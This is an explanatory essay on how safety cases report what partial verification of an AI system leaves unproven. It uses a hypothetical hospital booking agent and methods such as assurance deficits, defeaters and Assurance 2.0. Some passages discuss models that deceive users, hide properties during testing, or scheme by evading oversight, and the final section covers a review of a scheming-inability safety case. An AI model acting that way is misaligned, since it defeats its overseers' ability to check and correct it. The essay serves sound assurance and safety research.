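# Reporting what partial verification of an AI system leaves unproven

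## What it means to verify part of a system

Verifying an AI system means gathering evidence that it behaves as claimed. The evidence may be a mathematical proof about a piece of its software, an evaluation (a set of tests of how the system behaves), or an interpretability finding (a result about the computations inside the model). These usually cover less than the claim does. A proof covers particular components and properties, an evaluation covers the cases the testers tried, and an interpretability finding covers whatever part of the model the researchers could read. Partial verification is evidence of any kind that establishes a safety claim for some conditions but not others, and the part of the claim it doesn't establish is a gap, even if nobody has noticed it.

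Organisations rely on partial verification when they deploy AI systems because they rarely have anything better. Someone then has to tell the decision-makers what remains unproven, and the decision-makers have to judge how much it matters. Safety engineers worked on both tasks for reactors, aircraft and railways long before AI developers did.

### The parts of a safety claim

"The system is safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. A usable claim specifies a system, a property, a setting, a period and a limit on acceptable harm.

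In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants to let an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software through which it can act, change patients' appointments in 10,000 conversations a day. The hospital might want to rely on the claim that version 4 of the agent, with its present tools and permissions, will leak patients' data at most once and seriously delay at most one treatment by mishandling appointments over the next twelve months. The claim covers use by the hospital's patients through the booking website.

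The system in that claim includes more than the language model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed evaluation method that still awaits empirical testing, defines the system under evaluation as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. If the hospital gives the agent a new tool, the old evidence is about a different system. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) points out that a safety case should also fix the system's version and boundary. The hospital has to decide, for instance, whether the claim covers its patient database.

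The property specifies the harm that should not happen, which is different from a technical failure. As Srivastava notes, a safeguard can stop a failure before it reaches anyone, and harm can also occur when nothing has failed. For example, if a man logs in with his former wife's password and cancels her appointment, she is harmed even though the agent has worked as its designers intended.

The setting matters, as Kelly illustrates by asking the reader to try arguing that a house brick is safe without mentioning what anyone will do with it. The period matters because software, patients and hospital routines change. The limit matters because almost no system in use can achieve zero harm. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) accordingly defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", so someone has to decide what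 level is tolerable.

### The safety case

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. Safety cases spread after accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. In Kelly's account, the operators involved had safety standards and knew of safety concerns, but had not shown that they had thought about safety systematically. Regulators responded by making the companies that build and run dangerous systems responsible for arguing that those systems are safe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Makers of health software in England have their own clinical safety standard, NHS England's *Clinical Risk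 Management* (2018). NHS England consulted on improving it until September 2026.

A safety case has three elements, which Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, sets out as a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The author breaks the main claim into smaller ones and keeps going until each small claim can rest directly on a piece of evidence. The usual way to divide the claim is by hazard. For the booking agent the developer has listed three hazards and has one piece of evidence for each:

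- The agent might change a booking at a clinic where the user is not a patient. Every change that the agent requests goes through a permission filter, a separate program that allows or refuses it. The developer has a machine-checked proof, in which a computer has verified each step, that the filter blocks writes outside the user's clinic.
- The agent might show a user another patient's data. The developer ran 3,000 simulated conversations and found no such leak.
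- The agent might deceive a user, for example by reporting a change that it knows it has not made. The developer trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and should raise a flag when an answer is deceptive. It flagged nothing.

Kelly, who had reviewed many safety cases, found that authors commonly supply hundreds of pages of evidence without explaining how it bears on safety. Writing out the argument exposes a gap in the booking agent's file, which otherwise looks thorough. The proof covers writes to other clinics, the simulated conversations leaks, and the probe deception. An agent could pass all three and still, by honest mistake, move an urgent scan at the right clinic to next spring. The hospital's claim includes mishandled appointments, but the file contains almost nothing about them.

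### Five kinds of gap

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, defines an assurance deficit as any knowledge gap that prevents total confidence in a safety argument. How such a gap arises affects what a developer can report about it.

Some conditions are missing because the developer chose to exclude them. The booking agent's developer, for example, might test only in English and rule attacks by hospital staff out of scope. Such exclusions are legitimate, and Kelly expects the scope section of a safety case to name them, giving sabotage as an example. But they change the meaning of any coverage figure. The *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) counts coverage only inside a declared "operational envelope". If a medical chatbot's envelope is measles, questions about pneumonia do not affect the score. Two scores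 are therefore comparable only when their envelopes match, and a developer could raise a score by drawing a smaller envelope. Excluded conditions can also still occur in use. If the agent answers patients who write in Polish, the hospital is running it in conditions that the developer excluded.

Verification also leaves gaps when the evidence rests on unchecked assumptions. The permission filter has a real counterpart in Cedar, a language for writing permission rules from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS scientists have proved security properties of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. These proofs cover a mathematical model of the permission engine, while customers run separate code. A seminar notice, Imperial College London's *Cedar*, describes how the developers run millions of automated tests to see whether the code and the model agree, so they have tested this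 assumption but not proved it. Another assumption concerns the route that requests take. On its security blog, AWS describes a gateway between an agent and its tools that blocks every request the rules do not allow. This protects only against requests that go through the gateway. The hospital's proof likewise does not cover an overnight import job that writes straight to the calendar, or a login service that assigns a user to the wrong clinic.

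Tests also rely on assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues note that testers may unknowingly test a different version of the system, and that the test oracle, which decides whether a test has passed, may be faulty. If the booking agent's oracle searches only for patients' names and the agent gives away a phone number, the log will show no leak.

The testers also did not sample every case the claim covers. Real patients would produce 3,000 conversations in a little over seven hours. The claim covers twins who share a surname, a birth date and a clinic, but no simulated patient happened to have a twin. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI evaluations, asks authors to explain which use contexts, populations or deployment settings their tests represent poorly. This is a sensible request, but authors need to know enough about the real patients to see who is missing.

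Withholding evidence from the reader leaves a gap for the reader but not for whoever holds the evidence. The booking agent's developer may keep the transcripts and the probe's settings confidential and send the hospital a one-page summary. The developer then has better grounds for the claim than the hospital does, although both are reading the same claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, count a safety claim as "fragile" if, among other things, an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions. They add that a fragile claim may well be true. When British defence contractors cannot avoid restricting what a safety auditor may see, they must tell the Ministry of Defence about the restriction at the earliest opportunity.

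Finally, verification can miss dangers that nobody thought of. Complete assurance would mean considering every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, and Rushby observes that engineers must explore these potentially infinite spaces with finite resources. A sample argument in Hawkins and colleagues includes the explicit assumption that "all hazards are completely and correctly identified", which nobody can confirm by reading the list of hazards. Some failures may also be invisible until the system is in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives agents' reliance on outdated information as an example, and concludes that evaluation before deployment is inadequate for such problems. Three months after launch, for instance, the nurses might discover that the agent has been giving away the early slots they keep free for blood tests before chemotherapy.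 They had always kept those slots free by habit, and no field in the booking system recorded it.

A developer can list only some of these gaps in advance. It knows what it excluded and what it is withholding, though the hospital doesn't know what is withheld unless the developer tells it. The list of assumptions will be partial, because a proof has to state the premises its theorem uses, but nobody has to write down the assumption that the login service works. Nobody can list unsampled cases one by one, though a careful tester can describe types of patient that the simulation left out. For dangers that nobody thought of, the developer can report only who looked, for how long and by what method. Once somebody thinks of such a danger, it belongs in another category, perhaps as a new test or a new exclusion. The length of a list of gaps is a poor guide to how much remains unverified, because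 a developer who looks harder will usually have a longer list.

### Three strengths of claim

Reports on AI systems can also mislead by stating a result more strongly than the evidence allows. The claims "we saw no failure", "failure is rare" and "failure is impossible" each need different support.

"We saw no failure" describes tests that have already happened. The developer of the booking agent can say "we saw no leaks" without further argument, as long as the oracle worked.

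"Failure is rare" is a prediction about use, so testing it requires enough conversations that resemble the real ones. Even if the simulated patients were a perfect sample, 3,000 conversations without a leak would only show, at 95 percent confidence and by the formula Srivastava uses, that the agent leaks in fewer than about one conversation in 1,000. At the hospital's volume, that could still mean nearly ten leaks a day, and the hospital's limit was one a year. In Srivastava's scheme, such a claim is "unresolved", which he distinguishes from "safe".

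The claim that failure is impossible needs a proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in an interview in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* that testing samples a finite number of scenarios, while a proof covers every possible execution. He is right, and this is why the hospital should value the proof about its filter. But "impossible" applies only to the property in the theorem, and only while the theorem's assumptions hold, not to the whole safety case. Rushby distinguishes deductive steps, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive steps, in which they only strongly support it. The proof about the filter is deductive, but the step from "the filter blocks these writes" to "the agent is acceptably safe" is inductive, however good the proof is.

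"The probe flagged nothing" is the weakest kind of claim. Its value depends on how many deceptive answers the probe would miss, and the developer has not supplied that number. The hospital cannot use the transcripts to rule out deception either. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. They consider behavioural tests often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or robustness, but insufficient for showing that a hidden objective is absent.

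### Five views on the remainder

People who build and judge safety arguments disagree about how to handle what the evidence leaves uncovered. Some in safety engineering think the author should list each gap and justify leaving it open. A more demanding view is that the author should keep pursuing doubts until no credible ones are left. Others think the author should put a number on what remains uncovered, so that a decision-maker can compare it with a limit. In program verification, the assumptions a proof depends on can arguably define exactly what it leaves unproven. Sceptics answer that a written safety argument can hide gaps, since people may produce it to confirm a decision they have already made.

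## The view that each gap should be listed and justified

In 2011 Hawkins and colleagues proposed that a safety case should separate two arguments. In the safety argument, the author explains how the developer has dealt with each hazard. In the confidence argument, the author explains why a reader should believe the safety argument, lists the assurance deficits, and justifies leaving them open. The researchers call the pair an assured safety argument.

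### Why two arguments

Most authors write one argument and put everything into it. Hawkins and colleagues blame the loose test that authors apply to new material: "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?" Almost anything passes this test, so authors add documents just in case. The argument grows until reviewers cannot find its weak points, and a necessary step can go missing without anyone noticing.

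Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument makes it possible to apply a stricter rule to the safety argument. Every claim in it must be about the system or its parts, and must directly help explain how the developer keeps a hazard from causing harm. For the booking agent, "the filter blocks writes to other clinics" meets this rule. "Experienced engineers wrote the proof" belongs in the confidence argument, and only if it supports a particular step of the safety argument.

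The two arguments meet at what the researchers call assurance claim points. At each one, the author of the safety argument has asserted something that a reader might doubt:

- An inference, where the author asserts that several smaller claims are enough to establish a larger one. The booking agent's developer infers that the agent is acceptably safe because it will not write to other clinics, leak data or deceive users.
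- A piece of context, where the author asserts that some background information is right for this system. The developer's list of three hazards is context.
- A piece of evidence, where the author asserts that the evidence is enough to support a claim. The developer asserts that 3,000 clean conversations show that leaks are rare enough.

The confidence argument has to address both the trustworthiness and the appropriateness of context and evidence. Test results, for example, are trustworthy if the testers followed the procedure and nothing corrupted the records, and appropriate if tests of that kind can support the claim. Trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, so an author who doesn't separate the two might never argue for appropriateness.

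### Marking gaps on a diagram

Hawkins and colleagues draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language that began at York in the early 1990s. A technical specification on assurance cases for health software from the international standards body ISO (2025) gives it as an example. Volunteers from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintain its rules in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Rectangles hold claims, circles refer to evidence, and arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it. A small black square on an arrow marks an assurance claim point.

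The notation has two symbols for missing support. A hollow diamond under a claim's rectangle means the author has deliberately left that claim undeveloped. An oval with the letter A contains an assumption, which the author asserts without support and which the argument below it depends on.

If the developer drew the booking agent's safety case this way, it could put the claim "the agent will seldom delay a treatment by mishandling an appointment" in a rectangle with a hollow diamond underneath. The hospital would see at once that nobody had supported the claim.

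But the diamond marks only claims that the author knows to be unsupported. The claim about leaks has a circle beneath it, so it gets no diamond even if that evidence is weak, and any weaknesses have to go in the confidence argument. A hazard that nobody thought of has no rectangle at all. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions that using the notation does not make an argument true.

### What a confidence argument has to show

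A confidence argument should persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining deficits, and that those deficits are too small to cause concern.

The grounds usually concern how people built and tested the system, such as the quality of the test plan or the control of software versions. Hawkins and colleagues tell the author to continue until no reasonable observer would deny that the material offers positive evidence. This standard is easy to meet, because even one successful conversation is positive evidence that the booking agent works, so the argument depends mostly on how it handles the deficits.

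They describe a deficit as a blind spot, which might hide evidence for or against a claim. Suppose a developer claims that a program will always return a value, but nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The analysis might support the claim, or it might find an infinite loop, which would be counter-evidence. The author should therefore ask how likely the analysis is to find one. Listing deficits also helps people look for counter-evidence by giving the search boundaries.

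An author can justify leaving a deficit open by showing that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or by showing that the rest of the safety argument is not sensitive to the deficit, so that the system would still be acceptably safe if such evidence did exist. The researchers ask for both in their text, but in their diagram of the argument either is enough. Under the diagram's looser rule, a developer could leave open a deficit that might hide a disaster by showing only that this is unlikely.

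If the author cannot justify a deficit, there are four remedies. The developer can change the design, for instance by adding a hardware backup when nobody can show that the software is reliable enough. The operator can limit the conditions in which people use the system. The author can add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument with further evidence, such as tests that cover more of the software. The first two remedies can make a gap harmless without anyone having to find out what is in it.

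### The insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the safety argument divides that claim among five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

One piece of context is the design document. If it does not match the real pump, the safety argument may not apply to the device that patients wear. The researchers consider several ways this could happen. The word processor might have corrupted the document, but they argue that nobody has reported such faults and that engineers will test and analyse the finished pump, which would expose a mistake in the document. The author might also have cited the wrong version, a deficit that the researchers list but do not work through.

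A patient might also alter the pump after delivery. The researchers reply that the patients are generally responsible and that there are no reports of tampering. They add that the pump checks its own behaviour and would very probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm.

In both cases the claim about sensitivity is more convincing than the claim about counter-evidence. The pump's own checks work even if the patient doesn't report tampering. An absence of reports is good evidence only if people report reliably, and a patient who has tampered with a pump has some reason to keep quiet about it.

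Definitions can hide gaps too, even when they seem to cover every case. The safety argument divides doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and the researchers point out that the definition may leave it unclear whether an attacker's command counts as the patient's. The booking agent's developer would face the same question about the man who uses his former wife's password to cancel an appointment.

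### The booking agent's 3,000 conversations

The developer could apply the same steps to the claim that the agent will leak patients' data at most once in a year. The assurance claim point lies between that claim and the 3,000 simulated conversations. The clean result is real but modest evidence for the claim.

One deficit concerns trustworthiness, because the test oracle looked only for patients' names. The transcripts still exist, and someone could search them for phone numbers and addresses in an afternoon, so the developer doesn't need to argue that leaks of other details are unlikely.

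The lack of a test with twins is a deficit of appropriateness. If the agent finds a patient's record by surname, birth date and clinic, which twins may share, such a test might well produce a leak, so the developer cannot call counter-evidence unlikely. The safety argument is also highly sensitive to this gap, because nothing else in the file concerns leaks. The deficit fails both criteria, so the developer needs a remedy.

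The test also included too few conversations, which is a larger gap. By the formula that gave the figure of one leak in 1,000 conversations, the developer would need about 11 million leak-free conversations to support the hospital's limit with 95 percent confidence, three times as many as patients will have in the whole year. More simulation is therefore a poor remedy, especially since a simulator that contains no twins would not test those cases however many conversations it ran.

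The other remedies are more promising. The hospital could change the operation by sending patients with nearly identical records to a telephone line. The developer could add to the argument by asking the hospital's database staff to review which records the agent can read. The best remedy would be to change the design so that the database releases only the record of the patient who has logged in. The agent could then not show one twin the other's record, however badly it behaved. This would address both the missing twins and the small sample, because the safety argument would no longer depend much on the simulated conversations. It would depend on the login service instead, so the developer would have to add that dependence to the list.

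### How much effort a gap deserves

Because a developer could go on collecting evidence forever, Hawkins and colleagues say that the effort put into a deficit should reflect its risk. Experts judge how likely the assertion is to be false and how much a false assertion would damage the main safety argument.

This view extends a principle from British safety law, which requires companies to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the principle to its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The legal test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A company must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. It may decline a safety measure only if it can show that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

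Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the test starts from a presumption in favour of acting, so a company may have to adopt a measure even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE give two extreme examples. Spending £1 million would obviously be disproportionate to save five workers from bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The larger the risk, the further the cost can exceed the benefit before a company may refuse. Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with established good practice, but a new technology may have none, and then they have to weigh the risk directly against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. HSE accept that people will sometimes come to harm even when a company has done all that the principle requires.

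The same reasoning applies fairly well to gaps. If the booking agent's developer could prevent most leaks by spending two weeks restricting the database, refusing to do so would be hard to defend. Testing the agent in a language that only one patient speaks would be harder to justify, particularly if that patient can phone instead.

The extension leaves two difficulties. First, Hawkins and colleagues ask for effort in proportion to risk, but they do not say whether the law's presumption carries over. It is therefore unclear whether the developer must show that closing a gap would be grossly disproportionate or only that it has made a reasonable effort. The stricter reading is better for the hospital, since the developer saves the cost of investigating while patients bear the risk. Second, experts have to estimate the risk of a gap in the area where evidence is missing. Engineers who assess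 an insulin pump can draw on experience with earlier pumps, but there may be little such experience for a new kind of AI agent.

Effort also limits how many assertions an author can defend. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which builds on the 2011 proposal, advises writing confidence arguments where they matter most, such as for assertions that play a critical role, are unusual or are hard to support. For the booking agent, the 3,000 conversations would be an obvious choice.

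### Looking for reasons to be wrong

A developer who lists the gaps after finishing the system has a strong incentive to find them acceptable. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) responds to this problem of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion one has already reached and ignore evidence against it. Critics had argued that safety cases encourage this bias, notably after the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

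The revised method keeps the separate confidence argument but changes when and how the author looks for trouble. The author builds the safety argument one level at a time. After each level, the author stops and looks for significant challenges, meaning reasons why the argument might fail (other engineers call them defeaters). There are five ways to respond to a challenge:

- show that the challenge is mistaken
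- change the system or the safety argument
- write a confidence argument
- write an operational argument, which concerns how people will use and maintain the system
- monitor the system in use for signs that the challenge was right

Independent reviewers then look for challenges that the author missed. The author keeps a record of answered challenges so later readers can see what people worried about and why they stopped.

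Hawkins returns to the infusion pump and handles tampering better. The developer tests the pumps before release and shows that they are tamper-proof, instead of relying on patients' good character. Another challenge is that patients may not follow the user's guide. No factory test can rule this out, so the safety case requires training records and audits once the pumps are in use.

For the booking agent, the timing of challenges to the list of hazards might matter most. If the developer had challenged the list before building anything, a receptionist could have mentioned urgent scans being booked for the wrong month, and the developer could have designed a safeguard. Someone who raised the same point a week before launch would be asking for a delay.

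The method still relies on authors to challenge themselves, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group concedes that people do not always find it easy to criticise their own ideas. The group's guidance goes further, proposing that a safety case should argue for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system. It counts a safety case as successful if it shows decision-makers that nobody can yet support the main claim. That would help the hospital, but a developer with a product to sell may not consider it a success.

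It is an open question whether the revised method reduces confirmation bias in practice. Hawkins demonstrates it on one simple example and leaves trials on more complex systems and trials by independent developers to future work.

### Gaps that nobody lists

The most obvious objection to a list of gaps is that it can contain only what its authors thought of. Hawkins and colleagues anticipate this by asking authors to identify deficits as completely as practicable and to justify the claim that they have done so. They also put an assurance claim point on the pump's list of hazards, because an omission there might invalidate the whole safety claim.

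Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, found a flaw in how the 2011 proposal, which he co-wrote, handles that list. The proposal treats the list of hazards as context, and readers disagree about what context means. One reviewer may think the list merely explains the word "hazards" and so needs no checking. Another, reading a different part of the argument, may assume that somebody has already confirmed the list is complete. Neither checks it, and the system could go into service with a serious hazard unaddressed. The hospital's lawyer and its safety officer could easily read the booking agent's file in these two ways.

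Graydon recommends using context only to explain terms. In his version of the pump example, "the hazard log contains all credible hazards" becomes a claim with its own rectangle, and the author has to support it. This is an improvement because reviewers can no longer overlook the question of whether the log is complete, but it does not answer that question.

Hawkins gives a two-part answer. A confidence argument shows that qualified people followed a rigorous process to identify hazards and that others reviewed their work. An operational argument shows that users can report new hazards once the pump is in service. The process gives the hospital a reason to trust the list, though it cannot show that nothing is missing. User reports reveal some of the hazards the process missed, but often only after they have appeared. The first report about the lost blood-test slots might come from a patient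 whose chemotherapy had already started late.

The pump example shows how hard an omission is to see. Its 2011 list of hazards included electric shock, but the 2025 version does not. The later list begins with low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and Hawkins adds allergic reactions after a challenge based on experience with earlier pumps. The example is deliberately simplified, so the omission is not an error in a real safety case. But a reader who had only the later diagram could not notice the difference.

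Authors could search for gaps more systematically. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes applying a fixed set of guidewords, or prompts, to every part of the argument, so the author also knows when to stop. The group acknowledges that this depends on having a complete set of guidewords. An author who used an incomplete set would finish the search and still miss gaps.

### Gaps that several arguments share

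A safety case can also look stronger than it is when several lines of argument share a weakness. Hawkins and colleagues compare this to a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. They advise safety case authors to check for shared deficits when assembling the overall confidence argument, because confidence in the whole is more complicated than confidence in each part. Ten years later, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group repeats this advice almost word for word. Neither publication gives a procedure for the check.

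The omission matters because the sensitivity test depends on other evidence to make up for a gap. In the pump example, the researchers tolerate a possible error in the design document because tests of the finished pump would expose it. That works if the testers know independently how the pump should behave. If they took the correct doses from the same corrupted document, a pump that delivered the wrong doses would pass.

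The booking agent would have a similar problem after the change to its database. The database would release only the logged-in patient's record, and the permission filter would allow changes only at that patient's clinic. Both protections would fail together if the login service mistook one patient for another, even though they seem to guard separately against different hazards. Simulated conversations that began after login would not reveal the mistake.

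The justifications for different gaps can depend on each other. The developer might accept the small number of test conversations because the database restricts what the agent can read, and accept the untested login service because the conversations turned up no leaks. Each justification sounds reasonable to a reviewer who reads the list one entry at a time. To catch this circular reasoning, the developer would have to record what other evidence each justification relies on, then check whether that evidence has a gap of its own.

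## The view that doubts should be pursued until none is credible

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, start from a claim and ask why it might be false, whereas a developer who lists gaps starts from the evidence and asks what it fails to cover. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argue that confidence in a claim should grow only as someone removes reasons to doubt it. Engineers call this method eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use some of the same ideas but propose a stricter standard, under which a developer may stop pursuing doubts only when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy.

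### Three kinds of doubt

A defeater is a specific reason why part of an argument might be wrong. It can attack a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference, and the booking agent's file is open to all three attacks:

- A rebutting defeater attacks a claim with a counter-example. The developer claims that the agent does not leak patients' data, but it might show one twin the other's appointments.
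- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The 3,000 simulated conversations contained no leak, but the developer may have run them on version 3 of the agent, and the hospital is buying version 4.
- An undercutting defeater attacks an inference, so that the conclusion is doubtful even if the premises are true. The developer infers from the clean conversations that leaks are rare, but real patients may write differently from simulated ones.

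Each of these doubts needs a different check. Someone has to test the agent with twins, look up the version number in the test log, and compare the simulated messages with real ones. Another 3,000 conversations from the same simulator might not settle any of them.

Goodenough and colleagues call a successful test meaningless by itself until the author says which doubt it removes. The 3,000 clean conversations remove the doubt about whether the agent leaks in one ordinary conversation in a hundred, because they would almost certainly have exposed such a leak, but they don't remove the doubt about the twins. An author who had to state the doubt beside the test result would find it harder to present the result as general reassurance.

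### Counting the doubts

The researchers illustrate the method with the claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and logs from user trials show no errors. The researchers give six specific reasons why this evidence might not be enough, and treat four as ruled out. The other two are that the people in the trials, or the conditions in which they used the device, may have been unusual. The researchers write their confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six". They call this a Baconian probability, after the philosopher Francis Bacon, and stress that it has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true.

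The score is easy to misread. The booking agent's developer could remove nineteen doubts about how the agent spells clinic names, leave the doubt about twins unresolved, and report 19|20. A developer who thought of only one doubt and removed it would score 1|1, which counts as total confidence. Goodenough and colleagues find the second number "not so interesting" and care mainly about the doubts that remain, which they call residual doubt. The hospital would learn more from a list of those doubts than from the score.

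The researchers admit that anyone can go on raising doubts forever, and they say this disturbs most newcomers to the method. They stop when a statement seems so obvious that further doubt would not be credible. In the keypad example, one line of doubt ends with the statement that the reviewers followed accepted practice for such reviews. That is a reasonable place to stop because engineers have reviewed many keypads. The hospital has no equally settled practice for showing that a language model does not deceive patients, so it is harder to say where doubts about deception should end.

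### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, ask for what they call indefeasible justification. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they explain that developers must have considered and countered objections thoroughly enough to be confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". They judge a safety case from a positive and a negative perspective, then examine the remaining doubts.

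The positive perspective concerns whether the argument and evidence establish the claim. Each step should be deductive, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one, and each piece of evidence must have enough weight to pass a threshold. The booking agent's file fails at the top step, where the developer infers overall safety from claims about only three hazards. To make that step deductive, the developer would have to add and support the claim that no other serious hazard exists, and would then find it hard to overlook the mishandled scans.

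This test gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an argument is sound. An author may also attach probabilities to the claims to show which parts are weaker, but Barrett and colleagues note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that the absolute values mean little.

From the negative perspective, developers and reviewers look for defeaters and record what became of each. When someone attaches a defeater to a claim, the software that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop marks that claim and every larger claim that depends on it as "unsupported", even if the defeater is as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". If a receptionist mentioned scans booked for the wrong month, the hospital's main claim could therefore lose its support until somebody dealt with the point. The developer could show that the receptionist was mistaken, correct the argument, change the agent,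 or openly accept the problem as a residual risk.

Pursuing doubts until none is credible gives a lot of power to people who raise weak objections, since the developer must answer those too. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the burden by letting the developer close a mistaken objection with a short written explanation. The explanation stays on file because later reviewers may have the same worry.

The person who assesses the finished case writes a "sentencing statement", judging that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. The assessor also states which doubts were explored and what evidence could have disproved the claim. Before signing such a statement, a hospital safety officer would need to ask how many deceptive answers the probe misses.

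### When a doubt may stay

Despite its name, indefeasible justification allows some doubts to remain. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults because they have good evidence that two is enough, but three could still occur. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such a doubt if the developer has examined it and consciously decided to accept the risk. The risk is the likelihood that the doubt proves right and leads to a failure, multiplied by the harm that would follow.

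Under this view, risks fall into three levels. A significant risk is above the acceptable threshold by itself, so the developer must remove or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it, so ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Negligible risks stay below the threshold even when there are many of the same kind. When the system goes into service, the only risks that may remain are negligible ones and minor ones whose total the developer has kept under control.

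If reviewers suspect that a step in the reasoning is wrong, the developer has to investigate and eliminate the doubt. For example, the developer infers from the proof about the filter that the agent cannot change a booking at a clinic where the user is not a patient. This inference fails if the login service assigns the user to the wrong clinic, so the developer could not leave that possibility as a residual doubt.

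Bloomfield and Rushby also derive a limit on how much the remaining doubts can matter. If every part of an argument is correct, its conclusion is true. The chance that the conclusion is false therefore cannot exceed the chance that the argument contains a flaw:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(a step omits a case) + P(evidence is faulty) + P(a step does not apply here)

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95 percent sure that the agent will stay within its limits. Five doubts, each with a 1 percent chance of being right, would add up to the full 5 percent risk it accepts, although each seems trivial by itself. The sum is an upper limit on the chance that at least one doubt is right, even if several share a cause. But it includes only the doubts that somebody has identified, and for now Bloomfield and Rushby rely on experts' best efforts to estimate the risks and set the threshold.

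### How this differs from listing gaps

Hawkins and colleagues also ask authors to look for gaps and justify the ones they leave, so the two views can produce similar files. But in their 2011 method, the safety argument stands while a separate confidence argument explains its gaps, whereas in Assurance 2.0 the main claim has no support until the developer has resolved each defeater or accepted it as a residual risk.

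The stricter standard also closes the loophole in the 2011 diagram, which lets an author leave a gap because counter-evidence is unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply that likelihood by the harm, so an unlikely disaster might still count as significant. They also require the developer to add up the minor risks.

The two approaches also treat cost differently. Hawkins and colleagues match effort to risk, so a developer may sometimes stop because further investigation would be too expensive for what it might reveal. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers accept less confidence in return for less effort, but mainly for less critical systems. For a critical system, a doubt still counts however expensive it is to resolve, and a developer who cannot afford to resolve it may have to change the design or not deploy.

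### A review of a safety case from Google DeepMind

In 2026 six researchers applied Assurance 2.0 to a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Phuong and colleagues (2025) made that case in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, reasoning that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to scheme successfully. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment. Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini models for both abilities and concluded that a model that does not succeed on the tests "very likely" cannot scheme successfully in deployment.

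Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

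The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and some of its own defeaters more openly than most developers do. But they found that its claim lacked much of what a reader needs to test it. DeepMind ruled out "severe harm" without defining it, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the system was the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

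The period the case covered was also vague. DeepMind extended the case to "immediate successors" within four months but gave no measurable sign that would show it had expired. Such a sign matters because situational awareness and the planning that stealth requires also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to strengthen some of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe.

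The claim was also stronger in the diagram than in the abstract. The abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, while according to the diagram it "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned. The diagram's wording presented severe harm as impossible rather than very unlikely, and was not limited to scheming.

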